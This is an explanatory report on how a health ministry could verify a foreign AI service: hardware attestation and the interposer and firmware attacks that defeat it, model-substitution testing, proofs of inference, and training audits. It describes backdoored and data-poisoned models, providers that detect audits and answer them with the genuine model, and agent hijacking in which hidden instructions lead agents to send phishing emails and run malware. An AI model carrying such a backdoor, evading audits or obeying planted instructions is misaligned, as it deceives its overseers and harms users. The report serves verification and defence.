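Since September 2025, researchers have published four attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory. All four exploit compromises that chip makers accepted to encrypt the very large memories of cloud servers. The same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result, so someone watching the memory can learn to recognise it. The processor also cannot check whether the encrypted data it reads back is the latest version.

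The table includes SGX, an older Intel TEE that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory.

| Attack | Hardware affected | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Under €50 | Protected data |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | The key that signs attestations |
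| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and other secret keys on AMD |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | $159 in parts | Protected data and forged attestations on Intel TDX |

The attacker needs brief physical access to the inside of the server. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with British colleagues, says the attack leaves no trace and needs only limited access to the motherboard. WireTap's developers extracted the signing key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* adds that they used second-hand electronics. According to Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, TEE.fail takes about three minutes but also requires the attacker to have compromised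 the server's operating system. A company that owns the server would have no difficulty meeting that requirement.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe taking an attestation key from an Intel machine that had every current security update. With that key they could sign reports for any computer, including one with no TEE. They could also present an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. In one test they ran an interface to a language model with no protection, and it passed Nvidia's attestation. A clinic connecting to such a service would have seen every check succeed while the operator read the records.

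The DDRop attack prevents updates from reaching the memory, so the processor uses old data. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares encrypted memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates, whose owner would not notice that the latest entry was missing. On Intel TDX, the researchers read a protected virtual machine's memory and then restored it, leaving no sign of tampering. They also gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a legitimate one. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop was the first interposer attack to alter an up-to-date TDX system instead of only reading from it.

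The chip makers do not dispute the results of the 2025 attacks, but say they never promised to stop someone with physical access. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) says such attacks remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. SecurityWeek wrote that both companies seemed unconcerned about Battering RAM. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it cannot fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. They therefore expect interposers to keep working for the foreseeable future.

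The exclusions go beyond physical attacks. A host can watch a protected program's pattern of memory use and sometimes infer what the program is doing. AMD's *TDXRay*, a response to research on this technique, also calls it out of scope.

### Attacks through the firmware

Some attacks do not need an interposer. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two that researchers made public in November. Both work against AMD's SEV-SNP and require control of the hypervisor, and every host has that control.

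Mior also requires control of the server's start-up firmware and of a component such as a graphics card. It interferes as the chip sets up its protections, so the server appears to start normally but some protections are missing. Researchers at ETH Zurich used it to read and change a protected virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. They also made a malicious virtual machine produce valid attestation reports that described a harmless one. They tested one recent processor and think two older generations may also be vulnerable. Their own summary, *Mior* (2026), calls the attack "software-only".

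Skyfall uses data that the processor leaves behind in its cache. A team from ETH Zurich and Google used it to recover a disk-encryption key from a test machine. The project's website, *SKYFALL*, says the flaw also exposes AMD's decrypted microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor.

AMD treated these two flaws differently from the interposers because it does promise protection against software run by a malicious host. It lists a fix for each, dated 12 August. It planned to send server makers a further update for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December, so some servers may not have these updates yet.

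A user can normally avoid such flaws by refusing any server that has not installed the fix. AMD derives each chip's signing key partly from its firmware version, so a server with old firmware should be unable to pass as an updated one. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only method for extracting the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive these keys. Someone with that secret could sign a report listing any firmware version. A cautious ministry would have to reject that whole generation of processors, even those that appeared up to date.

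### When the suspect owns the building

Leaving physical attacks out of scope is reasonable for many customers. A bank that rents a server from Amazon may worry mainly about hackers and other tenants, and can rely on Amazon's guards to keep strangers away from the server's memory.

The health ministry has a different problem. If Moonshot ran an attested service in its own data centre, the company the ministry suspected would also control physical access to the servers. It could work undisturbed on one server, extract a key, and use it to make many unprotected machines pass attestation. De Meulemeester and colleagues list other ways to get access, including through dishonest technicians, tampering during delivery, and governments that compel a company to let them in.

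Some blockchain networks already face this problem because they let strangers contribute computers that pass attestation. Without needing to steal an attestation key, Chuang and colleagues extracted another key from one such computer on the Secret network and used it to obtain the master key that protected the whole network's data.

These are researchers' demonstrations, and an AI provider would take a considerable commercial risk by trying the same thing. But the equipment is cheap enough that cost would not deter anyone. A service that advertises attestation from a provider's own building therefore protects well against outsiders and junior staff, but much less against the provider itself.

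### Defences

The simplest defence is to have someone other than the provider run the model. If Google hosts Kimi K3, Moonshot cannot access the machines' memory without Google's help. The ministry must then trust Google not to attack its own machines, so it should choose a host with no reason to help the provider.

The ministry also needs to know that its records are going to that host. An attestation report shows which software is running, but not where. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a network connection. None stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The problem affected Meta's Private Processing and other systems.

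*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way for a confidential virtual machine to show that it is running in a particular cloud company's data centre. *TEE Anchor* (2026) would have organisations vouch for individual machines. The ministry could be stricter and accept only individual processors on its own list, so that a key stolen from any other machine would be useless. All these methods depend on an honest person having seen the machine in a secure building. They are practical for a ministry that rents a few dozen servers for years, but awkward if the host moves work between thousands of machines.

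Tamper evidence could show whether someone had opened a server since its last inspection. Seals and cameras are cheap, but the owner of the building controls the cameras and can replace the seals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment that engineers still have to develop. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reports that AMD is building protection against physical attack into its silicon, apparently in its Versal programmable chips. Such protection would not stop an interposer, which sits outside the processor. Earlier DDR5 interposers slowed the memory, which gave users some chance of noticing them, but DDRop's runs at full speed.

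Revocation limits the damage from a stolen key. The chip maker publishes a list of keys it no longer vouches for, and the clinic's computer rejects reports signed with them. But someone has to discover the theft first. A provider that had extracted a key from its own server would be very unlikely to report it, and its forged reports would carry a valid signature.

Spreading trust over several makers, as Apple promises to do in Google's data centres, prevents one dishonest company from defeating the checks alone. But there must be proof that the makers' reports come from the same machine. Otherwise an attacker can borrow a report from another machine, as TEE.fail's developers did with Nvidia's. The makers can also share a weakness. DDRop affects both Intel and AMD, so requiring a report from each would not protect a service from someone with access to both machines.

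### The chip maker's government

Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, as are Amazon, Apple and Google, which have their own TEEs or AI chips. A foreign user who replaces trust in a model provider with trust in attestation will therefore usually be trusting an American chip maker and, indirectly, the US government. In August 2025 the US government also agreed to take a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel.

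A government could order a chip maker to certify a signing key that is not in any chip. A computer with that key could pass attestation without a TEE, although a host would still have to direct the user's records to it. The government could also demand a firmware update with a hidden weakness. There is no public evidence that the United States has done either, and a chip maker would lose customers all over the world if such cooperation were exposed. A user cannot rule out either one by checking signatures, because the signatures would be genuine.

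A small episode in 2026 showed how much users depend on the chip maker even without government pressure. AMD switched off memory encryption on some consumer processors through a firmware update, without announcing or explaining the change (Constantin, 2026, *Your Ryzen CPU used to encrypt your RAM*). After complaints, AMD promised to restore the feature in July (Roach, 2026, *AMD will reinstate memory encryption on Ryzen 9000 CPUs*). These were not the server chips that run confidential virtual machines, and users did notice the change, but a subtle change to how the chip generated its keys would have been much harder to notice.

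### China's complaint about Nvidia

China has raised the same fear about American chips. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The American government had blocked sales of the chip to China in April and reversed that decision in July. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for exported chips to include tracking, and said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

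Nvidia denied the allegation. Its chief security officer, David Reber, published a blog post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He argued that a secret way into a chip would help hackers, and that no government should require one.

In August Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia told some suppliers to stop work on it. Nvidia said in November that the large orders it expected had not come. China also wanted its companies to buy more Chinese chips, so we cannot tell how sincere the security complaint was. Much as in the American treatment of Kaspersky, a foreign government's power over the supplier mattered more than any finding about the product.

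Nvidia could not easily have proved its denial. Even if it had shown Chinese inspectors the H20's design, the inspectors would still have needed to confirm that the manufactured chips matched it. This check is the hardware version of binary equivalence. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its design files as an open research problem.

The dispute also complicates one defence against interposers, which is to have a chip prove that it is in a guarded data centre. A European ministry might want that proof, while a Chinese company might see the same function as American surveillance. In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built optional software for estimating a chip's location. Making the software optional should reassure Chinese buyers, but it also lets a provider hide its machines' location by not installing it.

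### Chinese alternatives

A user who does not want to depend on American chip makers can consider Chinese ones. Hygon, a Chinese processor company, began with designs licensed from AMD. Its China Secure Virtualization encrypts virtual machines' memory much as AMD's system does, but with Chinese encryption standards and Hygon's own certificates. Huawei's Kunpeng processors have a protected area based on technology from the British company Arm. In 2024, Huawei researchers published a design for confidential computing on its Ascend AI chips.

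Outsiders have published far less about the security of these systems than about Intel's and AMD's. Some of the supporting software is open, but it does not reveal how the chip protects its keys. Britain's inspectors examined Huawei's network equipment, not the TEEs in its AI chips. The shortage of published attacks is therefore weak evidence that these systems are secure. Researchers can easily buy Intel and AMD servers and have spent years trying to break them, so users know about many of their flaws.

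If the ministry ran Kimi on Huawei chips in a Chinese data centre, the provider, the host and the root of trust would all be under one government.

### The same protocol, two users

A European hospital that uses Claude in an American company's data centre, on Intel and Nvidia chips with attestation, is well protected against a curious administrator and can detect an unannounced change to the model. Attestation adds much less protection against the US government, because Anthropic, the host and the chip makers are all subject to American orders, and the host could give officials physical access to the machines. SC Media notes that supporters have promoted confidential computing as a key technology for Europe's sovereign clouds, which are meant to reduce this dependence on American companies.

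Moving the machines to a European company's building would help, because the US government could no longer simply order the host to open a server. It would still have power over the chip makers. Anthropic might also refuse the arrangement, because it would have to send Claude's encrypted weights to the European machines, and TEE.fail and DDRop have shown that a machine's owner may be able to extract the data inside. Anthropic would therefore have reason to distrust the host, just as the hospital has reason to distrust the provider.

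An American hospital using Kimi K3 in the same data centre would rely on the same chips, checks and signatures. But in this case the company it distrusts, Moonshot, has no access to the machines, and China's government cannot make Intel certify a false key or make the American host fit an interposer. The hospital can be confident that Moonshot is not collecting its records, and it can use the attestation to check that the host is running the published weights. It would be much less confident if Moonshot ran the service in China, even on the same American chips, because Moonshot would then control the building.

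Attestation is therefore strongest when the chip maker and the host have no reason to obey the government that the user fears. The health ministry is wary of both governments, and no single cloud service can give it this protection against both. An American cloud would protect its records from China but not from the United States, whichever model it ran. A Chinese cloud with Chinese chips would do the reverse. If the ministry cannot accept either, it will have to buy the hardware after all and run Kimi in its own building with no outside connection. No one could then use a stolen signing key or a false certificate to collect the records.

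## Can a provider prove which model it runs and how it was trained?

Attestation can show which model a service runs, but only to users who trust the chip maker and whoever can open the server. Without special hardware, the health ministry could check for signs of a different model in the answers it receives, or ask the provider for a mathematical proof that particular weights produced each answer. Neither method would reveal how the provider trained the model. For that, the ministry would need evidence from the training itself.

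### Recognising a model by its answers

Providers have a financial incentive to substitute models. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe the main options in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. A provider can answer with a smaller model, or with a quantised copy of the promised one, which stores each weight less precisely and so needs less memory. It can also switch to another model only when the promised one is busy.

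A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, so even the genuine model will answer the same question in different ways. The ministry therefore has to compare many of the provider's answers with those from a reference copy, a trusted copy of the promised model. For Kimi K3, the ministry could download the weights and run them for a few hours on rented machines. It assumes the provider is honest unless the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain.

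Suppose the ministry asks Kimi's online service to name a colour. The reference copy says "blue" 50 per cent of the time, while a cheaper model that the provider might be using instead says it 40 per cent of the time. The ministry asks 270 times, in separate conversations, and accuses the provider if "blue" comes up 121 times or fewer. An honest provider would average 135 "blue" answers and be wrongly accused about 5 per cent of the time. A provider using the cheaper model would average 108 and escape accusation about 5 per cent of the time.

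More generally, if the genuine model gives an answer with probability p and the substitute gives it with probability q, the ministry needs roughly this many queries:

`n = ((z·√(p(1−p)) + z·√(q(1−q))) / (p − q))²`

Here z sets the two error rates. It is 1.645 when both are 5 per cent and 2.326 when both are 1 per cent, so cutting both to 1 per cent would take about 530 queries. The gap between p and q matters much more. If the provider used the cheaper model for only one request in five, "blue" would come up 48 per cent of the time, and the ministry would need about 6,800 queries to keep both error rates at 5 per cent, 25 times as many as before.

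*One Token Is Enough* (2026) proposes identifying models from single-token answers alone. This can work because models answer in consistent ways, such as picking certain numbers more often when asked for a random one.

The ministry could learn more from each query if the service reported the probability the model assigned to each token. It could then compare those probabilities directly with its own copy's, instead of estimating them from hundreds of answers. But providers can decline to report them. In March 2025, DeepSeek's service gave the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, and Anthropic's gave none. *API-TAIL* (2026) works around this by using the auditor's copy to calculate how likely the genuine model would have been to write each text the service returned.

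### What the tests catch and miss

Cai and colleagues tested several methods on substitutions they set up themselves, mostly with quantised models. They did not count how many commercial services cheat.

| Method | What they tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise a model's style | Original and quantised models with 7 to 72 billion weights, 10,000 training answers from each version | About 50% correct, the same as guessing |
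| Ask the model what it is | 500 questions to each model | Models named their family and developer, but rarely their size or precision |
| Compare the distribution of answers | 25 prompts to models with 70 billion weights | No better than chance when the quantised model gave 20% of the answers |
| Compare scores on standard tests | Four tests in mathematics, science and general knowledge | Quantised models usually scored about the same |
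| Look for identical answers with randomness off | 100 prompts to commercial services | Never an exact match with a local copy |

The classifiers detect bigger substitutions much more reliably. In earlier research, the same method told different models apart about 98 per cent of the time, and larger models from smaller ones in the same family about 80 per cent. If Moonshot had forwarded all of the ministry's requests to Claude, a comparison with Kimi's weights would probably have revealed it. But a customer whose requests Moonshot answered itself would have found nothing wrong, so each customer would have to run its own test.

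A provider can also recognise a test and send those questions to the genuine model. *Trust from afar*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, examines how many queries a tester needs to distinguish fine-tuned, compressed, backdoored and adaptive versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, from a trusted copy. The choice of questions mattered more than the type of change. One version switched between models and passed a test made of repeated tokens, but a single mixed set of questions exposed it. A backdoored version passed every ordinary test, but one query designed around its trigger exposed it. The ministry would not know the trigger, so it could not count on the same success. The paper also concludes that no statistical test can rule out a provider switching models during an audit.

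A detected mismatch does not prove fraud either. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) compared commercial services' answers with those of reference copies. According to *One Token Is Enough*, a third of the services running Meta's Llama models deviated from the published weights. Some may have quantised the model or watermarked its text, perhaps without telling customers. *API-TAIL* warns that comparing a service with only one reference set-up can mistake legitimate technical choices for substitution.

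The ministry has no reference copy of Claude, because Anthropic does not release the weights. It could compare Claude on Amazon's cloud with Claude on Anthropic's own service, but both versions come from Anthropic. It could also save answers from its trial period and compare later ones with them. That would help check claim 4, that updates will not change the service, but it would not reveal whether Anthropic had served the wrong model from the beginning.

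### Proving that certain weights produced an answer

A cryptographic proof removes the need for a reference copy. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the weights that prevents the provider from changing them later. With each reply, it sends a proof that the committed weights produce that reply from the user's prompt. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the reply reveals.

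The user's computer can check the proof without repeating the whole calculation. Many systems use the sumcheck protocol, which *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. In a small example, the provider claims that the formula h(a, b) = 3a + 2b + ab adds up to 11 over the four cases where a and b are each 0 or 1.

1. The provider adds together the cases b = 0 and b = 1, leaves a open, and sends the result, 7a + 2.
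2. The checker tries a = 0 and a = 1, gets 2 and 9, and confirms that they add up to 11.
3. The checker picks a random value, say a = 5, which turns 7a + 2 into 37. The provider now sends h with a fixed at 5, which is 15 + 7b.
4. The checker tries b = 0 and b = 1, gets 15 and 22, and confirms that they add up to 37. It then picks another random value, say b = 4, which turns 15 + 7b into 43.
5. The checker works out h(5, 4) for itself. The answer is 43, so it accepts the claim.

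A provider that falsely claimed a total of 12 would have to send a false formula in step 1. The true and false formulas are both straight lines, which cross at most once, so they would almost certainly give different values at the checker's random number. The provider would then have to send another false formula, which the checker would detect in step 5. Real systems pick the random number from an enormous range, so a false claim has practically no chance of passing.

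In this example, the checker works out h once instead of four times. With 40 variables, it would still work out h only once, instead of about a trillion times. In a real proof, h describes the model's arithmetic, and the commitment lets the checker confirm the last value without having the weights.

Producing the proof takes a lot of computation, but much less than it used to. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype the company built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes a rival system. The table compares both with zkGPT, an older system that Sanjaya and colleagues ran on ordinary processors instead of GPUs.

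| System | Model | Time to produce a proof | Compared with running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 147.7 seconds for 64 tokens | About 1,560 times |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 41 to 50 times |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens | 72 to 94 times |

Sable's proof of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. FlashProve's proofs are about 19 megabytes each and take about 17 seconds to check (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). A clinic could use either for an occasional important reply, but probably not for every message.

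The ministry could reduce the cost by demanding proofs for a random 1 per cent of replies after receiving them. At FlashProve's prices, this would still nearly double the computing bill. If the provider had used a substitute model for a tenth of its replies, the ministry would have a 99 per cent chance of catching it with 45 demands, which would take about 4,500 replies.

The two systems suit different providers. FlashProve hides the weights, so Anthropic could in principle use a system like it for Claude, although the published tests used Meta's Llama. Solberg says that a FlashProve proof covers only one token by default, and that a reply the provider cuts short still passes. Sable checks every token, the random choices among possible tokens, and the point where the reply stops. But about 20,000 of its proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so it suits only open-weight models such as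 Kimi.

FlashProve and Sable also require a change to the model. Services normally use arithmetic whose rounding varies with the hardware and the number of simultaneous requests, but a proof requires an exact result. Both systems therefore prove the output of a version that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 had the same most likely next token as the usual version in 86.3 per cent of positions. Two newer Qwen models lost little accuracy on standard tests when converted by Sable. However, even an honest provider could not always prove answers from the usual version.

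*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid this by proving the usual version. It allows for rounding and checks a random sample of the calculations. At the default setting, a provider could skip almost half the computation, or substitute almost half the tokens, in every reply and still pass. Reducing that allowance to a tenth would make each proof about 6.6 times as expensive. Song argues that common ways to save money, such as sending a whole request to a cheaper model, would exceed even the default limit. That may satisfy a customer worried about being overcharged, but the check could miss a single changed token that alters a dose in a reply to a hospital.

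Other researchers are also reducing the computation that proofs require by checking less. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves the calculations in randomly chosen layers and reports one run with a 70-billion-weight model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, whereas an older system took 388 seconds to prove one in full. However, the new method's proofs reveal some of the weights.

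A full proof gives strong evidence for claim 2, that the promised model is the one answering, without requiring the ministry to rely on a chip maker. The ministry would still need to know which model the commitment stands for. As with an attested hash, it could check this itself for Kimi but would need an auditor's help for Claude. The proof also doesn't protect patient records, because the provider has to process the records to produce it.

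### Why inspectors cannot simply rebuild a model

Even a perfect proof of which model a provider runs would not establish claim 3, that the model contains no planted behaviour. An inspector trying to match the binary equivalence check on Huawei's equipment would have to repeat the training with the same data, software and settings, then compare the resulting weights with the provider's.

The inspector would first need the data, which most providers keep secret. Training is also far more expensive than compiling a program. Sanjaya and colleagues cite a training cost of $40 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

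An inspector with the data and money to repeat the training would still be unlikely to get the same weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a computer keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because it rounds back to 100 each time. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101 after rounding. Thousands of chips training a model together may do their additions in a different order each time, and each small difference affects every later step. Even if the provider described its training honestly, the inspector can therefore end up with different weights and a completely different hash.

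The inspector has to accept weights that are close but not identical, and must decide how much difference to allow. A dishonest provider could try to hide a backdoor within that allowance.

### Checking the training in pieces

In 2021 researchers proposed proof-of-learning, which lets an auditor check a training run without repeating all of it. The trainer saves the weights at intervals and records the data and settings used between saves. The auditor then repeats some of the intervals and checks whether the results come close to the saved weights.

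Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, consider this too expensive for large language models and too weak against backdoors, which may require only small changes to the weights. Their alternative, Proof-of-Training-Steps, checks each step as it happens:

1. The trainer and the auditor start from the same weights.
2. The trainer updates the model using one batch of data. The auditor receives the new weights and the recipe, which includes the batch, the settings, the random seeds and, where relevant, details of the software and hardware.
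3. The auditor repeats the update, but freezes the model's early layers and changes only the last one or last few.
4. The auditor measures the distance between its version of those layers and the trainer's. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the auditor rejects the step.

The auditor sets the threshold by repeating honest training with different randomness and measuring how much the results vary. Checking only the last layers saves work, and Seddik and colleagues found these layers especially sensitive to poisoned data.

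Seddik and colleagues tested the scheme on four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. In one attack, the trainer secretly added examples that taught the model to refuse legitimate requests containing a trigger. When these examples made up 10 per cent of a batch, a Llama model refused 56 per cent of requests with the trigger and 8 per cent of those without it. They report that the auditor could reliably detect poisoning at this level for about 30 per cent of the cost of training.

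Kimi K3 is almost 1,900 times larger than the largest model in these tests, so the results may not carry over. The auditor would also have had to be present from the start, or Moonshot would have had to keep the weights from every step. At 2.8 terabytes per step, the weights from 100,000 steps would fill 280 petabytes. An auditor could check a sample of the steps, but would then miss an attack confined to the others.

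The scheme's most important assumption is that a dishonest trainer will lie about the data. The scheme catches a trainer who uses a poisoned batch and reports a clean one, but if the trainer hands over the poisoned batch, the auditor's result will match and the step will pass. Seddik and colleagues have in mind a supervisor who is checking an employee and knows what the data should contain. A foreign auditor of Moonshot would have to recognise the poisoned text among trillions of words that Moonshot had chosen.

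A zero-knowledge proof of training could in principle let an auditor check the training calculation without seeing the data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports a proving time of 131 seconds for a 512-token challenge on a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, a proof covering a trillion tokens would take about 8,000 years on the same hardware, so a practical scheme would have to check only a small sample. Like Proof-of-Training-Steps, it could show that the provider used certain data, but not that the data was harmless.

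### What published data adds

A few developers publish their training data and code as well as the weights. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle does this for its OLMo models and also releases weights saved during training, so anyone can repeat part of the training without the developer's cooperation. Researchers can also search the training data for suspicious phrases. If the finished model behaves oddly, they can look for the documents that may have caused it, and they could retrain a small model without those documents to see whether the behaviour disappears.

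Outsiders cannot do any of this with Kimi or Claude. Publishing the training data still does not guarantee that anyone will recognise a planted document, since the words in a trigger may be harmless in themselves. AI models can now read far more of the data than people could, but they need criteria for what counts as suspicious. The ministry would probably also have to accept a less capable model.

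EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and OpenMined have demonstrated that outside evaluators can query a training dataset while its owner keeps it private. This could help a regulator check for specific material, such as texts that mention a particular hospital. But the regulator would need separate evidence that the provider had trained the model on that dataset.

### Trusting the tools

Even publishing the data and code would not rule out a dishonest compiler of the kind Ken Thompson described in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Thompson's compiler contained two extra pieces of code. One recognised the login program and made it accept an extra password that Thompson knew. The other recognised the compiler's own source code and inserted both pieces into any new compiler built from it. Thompson could then delete both pieces from the source code, and the backdoor would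 still return whenever someone used the existing compiler to build a new one from the clean source.

An auditor of AI training has to rely on compilers too, and on the libraries and chips that carry out the arithmetic. Providers also use existing models to write some training text and to score a new model's answers. An older model with a hidden tendency might pass it on through text that looks innocent, so an inspector who read the new model's training data would see nothing wrong.

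Programmers can defend against Thompson's attack by building the suspect compiler's source with a second compiler from an unrelated supplier, using the result to build the source again, and comparing the output with the suspect compiler. A difference would suggest that one of the compilers has been tampered with. The comparison works because a compiler can produce exactly the same file every time. Repeating a training run usually doesn't produce exactly the same model, so an auditor with a second, independent set of training tools would find differences whether or not anyone had cheated.

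The same kind of defence can protect the software that checks proofs. FlashProve includes two checkers, a fast one written in C++ and a slow one written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The two agreed on every test proof. Pogorelec reports Anthropic's warning that the paper, the Lean version and the running code might not match exactly, so users still need to do some inspection.

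### How evidence weakened an old suspicion

In October 2026, a discovery about American cryptography showed how much reproducible evidence can achieve. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that computers use for digital signatures. Hashing a number called a seed produced a value that helped define each curve, so nobody could easily choose that value directly. But someone could have tried many seeds until one produced a curve with a secret weakness. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds and did not explain where they came from.

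Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that people had good reason to be suspicious of the curves, since the NSA did put a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, recalled that the curves' seeds came from hashing a joke, something like a request to give "Bob and Jerry" a raise. This was the best available explanation, but nobody could find the phrase.

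Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that the NSA generated the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves with an ordinary random number generator, which it started from the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed this with a separate program that produced the same seeds. For the widely used curve P-256, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the NSA's program accepted the 1,842nd seed it tried. Anyone can repeat the calculation without trusting the NSA or Anthropic.

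If the NSA chose the seeds this way, it had little freedom in choosing them, though the discovery does not reveal what the agency intended. The years 1997 and 1998 contained about 63 million seconds, or roughly 2²⁶ possible starting times. Valsorda also allows for a choice among the first 16 acceptable curves from each starting time, for a total of about 2³⁰ possibilities. The best-known theory of how the NSA could have rigged the curves required 2⁷⁰, about a trillion times as many.

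About half the acceptable seeds never appeared in the standard, and nobody knows why. Valsorda's allowance of 16 curves is meant to cover this. Anthropic also notes that most researchers already trusted the curves, so the evidence mainly removed a decades-old doubt.

A model provider could easily publish the random seeds for its training, but this would settle little, because it would also have to account for its choice of training text. Five words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 20,000 already allow more than 2⁷¹ possibilities, and Moonshot and Anthropic chose trillions of words.

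## What can ordinary tests show about a foreign model's behaviour?

Outsiders can question the finished models, even though they cannot check the trillions of words that Moonshot and Anthropic chose for training. The health ministry could test Claude this way as easily as Kimi, because the tests require only black-box access, which means seeing a model's inputs and outputs. Such tests are good for measuring how often a model does something, but much less useful for explaining why.

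### Building a test

Suppose the ministry wants to know whether Kimi leaves allergies out of summaries more often when the patient comes from Taiwan. It could find out as follows:

1. Staff write several hundred invented patient records and make two versions of each, which differ only in the patient's birthplace.
2. They run every prompt several times, because a single answer may not be typical.
3. They give the same prompts to other models. If Claude makes the same mistakes, Chinese training is probably not the cause.
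4. Someone grades the answers by a written rule, without knowing which model or version each came from. Testers often use another AI model for this and check a sample by hand, since the grading model may be biased too.
5. They repeat the whole test in each language the clinics use.

The rarer the mistake, the more answers the ministry needs to test. If Kimi omitted an allergy from 20 per cent of ordinary summaries and 30 per cent of those for Taiwanese patients, the ministry would need about 290 summaries of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. If the rates were 1 and 1.5 per cent, it would need about 7,750 of each.

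Tests that compare a model's answers across languages also need a control language, because comparing only English and Chinese cannot show which of the two is unusual. China Media Project (2025) describes how the project SpeechMap asked several Chinese models 50 questions on subjects sensitive in China. It asked them in English, Chinese and Finnish, with Finnish as the control, and used an AI model to sort the answers into three categories.

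### What CAISI has measured

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has published a series of tests of Chinese models. CAISI ran its July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3 jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

| Model | Published | Agent hijacking | Harmful requests | Political censorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | 12 times more likely than with American models | 94% answered after a jailbreak, against 8% for American models | Four times as many misleading party narratives as American models |
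| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Not reported | Not reported | High in Chinese, low in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| GLM-5.2, from the company Z.ai | July 2026 | None with publicly known attacks | Mixed | Not reported |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Not reported | Attempted the cyberattacks it was given | Not reported |

CAISI uses "agent hijacking" for what Microsoft calls an indirect prompt attack, in which hidden instructions take over an agent. The DeepSeek figures come from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The two in the first columns are for R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

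The ministry should care more about hijacking than about harmful requests. A jailbreak requires a user who wants to misuse the model, and a nurse asking for a summary doesn't want to. But any stranger can try to hijack the agent by sending an email that it reads.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the hijacking test in more detail. The testers gave the model an imitation workspace and hid attacks in its emails, calendar and documents. For each situation, they used one set of examples to find the most successful of 31 published attacks, then measured its success on another set. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. The testers also used software that kept revising its attacks to suit the model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these revisions than the other open-weight models, but fewer than closed American models. Vulnerability to hijacking therefore varies between Chinese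 providers, so a buyer cannot infer it from the country of origin.

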